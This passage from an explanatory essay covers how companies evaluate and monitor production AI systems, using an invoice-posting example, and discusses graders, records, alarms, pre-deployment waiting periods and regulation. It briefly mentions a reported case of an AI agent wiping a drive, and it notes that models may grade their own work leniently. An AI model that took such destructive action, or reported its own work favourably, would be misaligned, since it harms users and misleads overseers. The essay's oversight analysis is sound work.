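Here this gives (0.768 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.72. Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The company has to estimate a and b by having people label a sample of the entries the grader has marked.

The rate of agreement between grader and clerk is a poor substitute for these two numbers. This grader agrees with the clerk on 88% of entries. But if the system were right 95% of the time, a grader that passed every entry would agree on 95% while catching no errors.

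Estimating b requires many wrong entries, and an accurate system produces few. At 95% accuracy, 400 labelled entries contain about 20 wrong ones, so an estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Adding wrong entries on purpose would help, but made-up mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones.

In a second correction, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, the company takes the grader's pass rate over all entries and adds the average of the clerk's verdict minus the grader's on a random sample. If the grader passes 76.8% of 10,000 entries, and the clerk's pass rate on 400 further entries is 4.8 points lower than the grader's, the estimate is 72%.

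With the error rates above, the 95% range for this estimate is about ±3.5 points, compared with ±4.4 for the clerk's 400 verdicts alone. Adding the grader makes the estimate from 400 human labels about as precise as one from 650 human labels alone, but the human labels are still needed. If the grader disagreed with the clerk on more than about a fifth of entries, this combination would be less precise than the clerk's sample alone.

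Both models are likely to make some of the same errors. If they misread a smudged digit the same way, the grader will pass the wrong amount. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in answers presented as their own, so a model may also grade its own work more leniently. A company that uses one model for both jobs should at least present the entry to the grader as someone else's.

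The impossibility argument also applies to graders. A grader that is given only the invoice, the entry and the score has no information that distinguishes the two worlds. If its instructions predate the new tax rule, it will pass gross amounts just as confidently as before. It could detect the fault if someone gave it the new rule, or a later document such as the supplier's statement.

### When the grader changes

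A grader is also a model in production, and its supplier may replace it. Suppose a new version of the invoice grader still passes 95% of correct entries but now passes 50% of wrong ones, and the company keeps using the old correction.

| Situation | True accuracy | Share passed | Estimate with old correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 72% | 76.8% | 72.0% |
| New grader, same system | 72% | 82.4% | 80.6% |
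| New grader, worse system | 62% | 77.9% | 73.7% |

In the second row, the system appears to have improved by almost 9 points, although it has not changed. In the third, true accuracy has fallen by 10 points, but the dashboard shows a slight rise.

The company can detect a new grader's leniency by running every version of the grader on a fixed set of entries that people have already labelled. At 72% accuracy, 112 of 400 such entries would be wrong. The old version would pass about 34 of those wrong entries and the new one about 56, a difference too large to blame on chance.

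A fixed set does not show how accurate the grader is on new kinds of entries. If the grader passes 20% of wrong entries from typed invoices and 60% of those from handwritten ones, its overall error rate depends on the mix, and a set collected last year has last year's mix. The company therefore also needs people to label a random sample of current entries.

With fresh labels each month, the correction based on differences does not assume that the grader's error rates have stayed the same. It requires only that the same version of the grader mark all of that month's entries, including the clerk's sample. If the supplier replaces the grader halfway through the month, the company can run the new version on the earlier entries or calculate a separate estimate for each half.

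## Rules that keep quality records usable

A company can correct for a new grader only if its records show which version graded each entry. The records should also show which program produced each of the system's own confidence scores and under what conditions, because nobody can check a score months later without that information.

### One invoice, two records

Suppose the invoice company's pipeline is overloaded at the end of a month. The main model misses its time limit, and a simpler fallback program posts an invoice for 1,500 as 150. The supplier database has also returned default values for 5 of the 20 inputs. The supplier complains 13 weeks later, and an analyst looks up the decision.

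| Field | Badly kept record | Well-kept record |
|---|---|---|
| Amount posted | 1,500, typed over the original 150 | 150 |
| Path | No such field | Fallback, after a timeout |
| Version | Main model 3.2 | Fallback program 1.4 |
| Confidence score | 0.95 | Empty |
| Reason for no score | No such field | Fallback program gives no scores |
| Last calibration | No such field | None for this program |
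| Inputs present | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct amount | No such field | 1,500, in a linked record from 13 weeks later |

The bad record would pass a check for empty fields because every field is full. But the pipeline copied the version from a settings file that names only the main model, and filled in the main model's usual score of 0.95. If the analyst learns of the error from the supplier, the record will lead them to the wrong program.

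Many such records lead to bad decisions. In the earlier example, 40% of decisions took the fallback path, and only 80% of those were right. Overall accuracy was still 89%, just above the release threshold. If every record shows a score of 0.95 from the main model, an analyst will recalibrate 0.95 to 0.89 for both programs, and the company will release everything. If the records showed the path, the company could send only the fallback entries to the clerk.

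The date of last calibration is useful only when recorded with the version. If the company calibrated version 3.2 in March and the supplier replaced it with 3.3 in April, readers can tell from the two fields that nobody has checked the new version's scores.

When a score is empty, the record should include the reason, because the cause determines what needs fixing, if anything. If the model's interface returned an empty list, somebody has probably changed a setting, but if a fixed rule made the decision, nothing is wrong. Solozobov's proposed record format also has a field for what a system should do when another system fails, such as stop, retry or continue with lower quality. Filling it in would show whether the company had planned the fallback.

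Later outcomes belong in a separate record. If 280 of 1,000 audited entries are wrong and the clerk types the right amounts over them, the next analyst will find 1,000 correct entries. Solozobov's format guards against this by sealing each record with a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the contents. Sealing can create a legal problem, because people can sometimes require a company to erase their personal data. His suggestions include storing hashes or pseudonyms instead of personal details, and revoking the key to encrypted data.

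Most companies can store the extra fields cheaply. If the fields take 50 bytes per entry, 1,000 entries a week need 50 kilobytes, though a system that makes a billion decisions a day would need 50 gigabytes a day. Storing the calibration date once per model version would save some of that space. Companies would probably spend more on the engineering work needed to pass the path and version through every step of the pipeline.

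### Alarms for missing scores

If 50 of the week's 1,000 entries have no score, the missing share is 5%, and an alarm set at 10% does not go off. But if all 50 are among the 100 entries that the system posted in its busiest hours, the missing share for those hours is 50%. The company can see this only if it calculates the share separately for busy and quiet hours.

Monitoring should also track the share of entries with missing scores separately for each path. The fallback program never gives a score, so an alarm on its missing scores would never switch off. A better measure for that path is the share of traffic that takes it. On the main path, nearly every entry should have a score, so even a small rise in missing scores suggests a fault.

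Splitting leaves fewer entries in each group, so chance matters more. Suppose 1% of main-path entries normally lack a score, and an alarm goes off when three or more entries in an hour lack one. With 50 entries an hour, this would happen by chance in about 1.4% of hours, or roughly once every two weeks if the system runs 40 hours a week. Raising the threshold to five would reduce false alarms to about one every three years, and the alarm would still go off in 98% of hours when a fault removed a fifth of the scores.

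### The container fallacy

The badly kept invoice record would pass a format check, and a company might show it to an auditor as proof that it logs its decisions. Solozobov's *DEMM-Bench* uses the term "container fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that because a log exists, it contains the information needed to answer a particular question. The paper's motivating case is a December 2025 report that an AI agent, Antigravity, had wiped a drive. The damage was obvious, but an investigator would still have to establish who had authorised the action and on what basis.

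The benchmark covers eight kinds of record, such as signed chains of delegated authority and logs from firewalls that screen an agent's actions. Each kind appears once intact and seven times with something missing or contradictory, for 64 cases in all. The questions include who acted, for whom, under which policy and with which model version. Only the eight intact cases hold enough evidence to answer them.

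| Method | Accepts a record if it has | Accepted | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace present | Any trace linked to the decision | 56 | 48 |
| Schema present | A part that passes a format check | 56 | 48 |
| Ledger present | A signed or tamper-evident entry | 40 | 32 |
| Checklist | Four standard kinds of document | 8 | 0 |
| Validator | Whatever its own record type requires | 8 | 0 |
| Property scorer | Evidence for each question | 8 | 0 |

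The ledger result shows a limit of sealed records. A hash can confirm that nobody has altered a record since the decision, but it can't supply a policy or model version that the record never contained.

The error rates depend on the mix of cases. The first method wrongly accepts 75% of all 64 cases, but a method that accepted everything would wrongly accept 87.5%, and one that rejected everything would wrongly accept none. If only a tenth of a company's records were damaged in these ways, the first method would wrongly accept about 9% of the company's records.

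The benchmark gives less support to Solozobov's own approach. His property scorer checks each question separately, but a simple checklist correctly accepted and rejected the same number of cases. The scorer should have the advantage of also identifying what is missing, but it scored only 56% of the individual properties correctly, and 25% when the record had conflicting information about who had acted. He describes it as conservative and does not claim it is the best possible method. None of the eight kinds of question covers whether a confidence score was calibrated, so a record could pass the benchmark and still be useless for detecting calibration loss.

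*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) illustrates the same problem with two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. The first introduced the model in a randomised order, records when doctors disagree with it and monitors its calibration, so it can compare the model with the care it replaced. The second has only the accuracy figure and can't tell whether the model helped. It could start auditing now, but that would not recover the missing comparison.

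A company can test its records by having someone outside the team pick 20 past decisions at random and try to find the path, version, score, last calibration and outcome of each from the records alone. Even if that person succeeds for all 20, up to 14% of the records could still be inadequate (at 95% confidence), but a few failures would show that something needs repair.

### Commitments before launch

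Good records still let a team choose a favourable interpretation once it knows the results. Srivastava and Sah propose that an organisation should act only if its confidence that the evidence supports the decision exceeds a threshold set in advance, with a higher threshold where mistakes do more harm. They leave open how to calculate that confidence, so in practice a company needs conditions that it can count. The invoice company might write down three before it launches a new version:

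- **Release:** the version gets at least 90% of 900 new invoices right. Every further attempt uses a new sample, and the team records how many attempts it made.
- **Review:** entries below 0.889 go to the clerk. This threshold changes only if the costs of errors or reviews change.
- **Rollback:** the clerk checks 200 released entries a week. If 30 or more are wrong two weeks in a row, the old version returns.

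The rollback rule requires two bad weeks in a row because acting on one would cause too many false alarms. If the true error rate is an acceptable 10%, a week's sample contains 30 or more errors less than 2% of the time. But if one such week triggered a rollback, a year of weekly checks would have a 58% chance of causing at least one unnecessary rollback. Requiring two reduces that chance to between 1% and 2%. If the error rate rises to 20%, the rule has a 94% chance of restoring the old version after two weeks. The extra week costs about 540 in additional errors if the company releases 600 entries a week. The company also has to keep the old version ready to run, along with its threshold and any corrections to its scores.

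AI companies make similar commitments in their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment and schedules for evaluations among them. A condition for halting deployment is weak if the company alone decides whether the model has met it.

A measure fixed in advance can also turn out to be wrong, as happened when OpenAI found faulty tests in a programming benchmark. The company must then be able to change it, but the team waiting to release should not make that decision. If the invoice team dropped handwritten invoices from the audit, for example, it would remove 200 of the 1,000 audited entries, of which only 90 were right. Measured accuracy would rise from 72% to 79% without any improvement in the system. Someone outside the team could approve the change if it is reasonable, provided the dashboard shows both the old and new measures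 for a few months.

This separation causes delay, and the outsider usually knows less about the system than the team does. The German supervisors who approved banks' risk models were independent, but the models they approved still understated risk. The outsider therefore needs evidence that does not come from the team, such as the results of a random audit.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with an advisory group and overseen by a board committee, so the post does not guarantee a second opinion on every decision.

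In November 2026, OpenAI also agreed to let in four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not only because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on METR's evaluation in June, when OpenAI could decide whether to approve the published text. Apollo still can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The post describes the agreements as welcome but weaker than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

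### A waiting period before internal use

AI companies often use a new model internally before releasing it, for example to write code or to help build the next model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing only before public release is too late, because internal use can do harm and even an unused model can be stolen.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 11 November 2026) proposes a legal minimum period for safety testing. A developer would file a hash of the model's exact weights with an auditor, and could then use that version only for safety tests until the period ended. The period would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident. The developer could keep training during the wait, because a ban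 on training would encourage it to save fewer versions for testing.

A fixed waiting period is useful because a team with a deadline can't shorten it. But the rule would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to finish its wait, so someone has to measure the difference in capability. annawang proposes a penalty for a developer that wrongly claims an exemption, but the developer would still benefit from a test that made its new model look only slightly better.

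Anthropic adopted a narrower rule on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days. He mainly wants to slow the cycle in which AI systems help build better ones, whereas annawang's main aim is to guarantee time for tests.

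Even for testing, 10 or 14 days looks short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three of those weeks on active evaluation.

The wait may also slow AI progress less than its length suggests. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the wait to a published model of how AI research might accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures come from a single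 forecasting model, and they are not a reason to avoid using the time for tests.

*Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic enforces its own rule. Safety and security work is exempt, and the company decides which work counts. Filing a hash with an auditor would prove when the wait for a particular version began, but not that nobody used that version early. To establish that, the auditor would need complete logs of internal use and would have to make sure the logs could show any early use.

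Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports a wait but wants the public to have the model during it. He argues that a model whose safeguards are too weak for public use is also too dangerous to help build its successor. Public use finds faults that tests miss, as it did within days for the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Patel would still let companies take time to build safeguards first. *Beware delaying public deployment* similarly warns against delaying public release unless development and internal use are delayed too. But safeguards can fail in different ways in the two settings. Millions of strangers may find a way to misuse a model that a few hundred monitored employees would use safely, so a model that fails the public standard is not always more dangerous in internal use.

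### What laws and supervisors require

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties, but they do not yet apply to the systems it classes as high-risk. Once they do, these systems must log events automatically throughout their life. Solozobov notes that both the providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs for at least six months. Article 15 requires providers to state a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on its performance after it goes on sale.

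An amending law postponed these duties and entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month. *DEMM-Bench* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Software that only posts a company's own invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk.

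Six months is too short for some calibration checks. A borrower may default one to three years after the lender's decision, and if the lender has deleted the log by then, it can't compare the score with the outcome. The Act sets six months as a minimum and requires a period that suits the system's purpose, so a lender can keep its logs longer, though data protection rules may limit how much personal detail it keeps.

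In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set out their expectations for bank models in guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for continued monitoring of models in use and for comparisons of their outputs with actual outcomes. For a default probability, such a comparison is a calibration check, although the guidance set no particular measure or limit. Supervisors can replace guidance without a new law, so a bank has to confirm which version applies before relying on the 2011 text.

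In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on plans for changing AI software in medical devices after approval. A manufacturer can describe future changes, such as retraining, and the tests they must pass. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. This is an advance commitment much like the invoice company's, with a regulator as the outside party. The agency and its British and Canadian counterparts also published principles in 2021 that recommend monitoring models in use.

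None of these texts expressly requires every company to monitor calibration. A provider could monitor its declared accuracy and still miss confidence scores that had become too high, as a detector that tracks only the error rate can. Solozobov links the AI Act's duty to log risky situations to confidence scores and threshold alerts, but this is his interpretation, and the wording he quotes mentions neither.

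### Ignored alarms, expense and new targets

Every added alarm can go off for no reason, and people stop responding when most alarms are false, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Suppose the invoice company checks 20 indicators every working day, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The company will get about 52 false alarms a year. If two real faults occur that year and the alarms catch both, only one alarm in 27 is real.

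To fix this, the company can keep all 20 indicators in the records for later investigations and attach alarms only to the 5 that would lead someone to act. That leaves 13 false alarms a year. Reducing each indicator's false-alarm rate to 0.1% leaves one or two, so most alarms would be real if the stricter limits still caught both faults. However, stricter limits would catch some faults later and miss some small ones.

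The expense of checking is a good reason to check less where little can go wrong. If the company releases 1,000 entries a week with 99% accuracy and each error costs 9, errors cost 90 a week. Checking 100 entries a week would cost 100, while checking 100 a quarter would cost about 8 a week. But if accuracy fell to 90%, errors would cost another 810 a week, and with quarterly checks the company might not notice for up to 13 weeks. A company whose suppliers and software rarely change can reasonably take that risk.

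New rules can also become targets, as Goodhart's law predicts. A team that must keep missing scores below 2% can write 0.9 in every empty field, and a team that must give a reason can always choose "other". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* raises a similar concern about laws that would require AI companies to publish risk reports, since a company could satisfy the wording without giving a frank assessment.

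An outsider can detect some of this by comparing a random sample of records with the raw output of the programs that made the decisions. A sudden rise in the share of identical scores is another sign, though it can have an innocent cause, such as a model that tends to output round numbers. The company can also reduce the temptation to invent scores by making sure a team is better off leaving the field empty when it has no real score. For example, it could send unscored entries to the clerk without charging the reviews to the team's budget.
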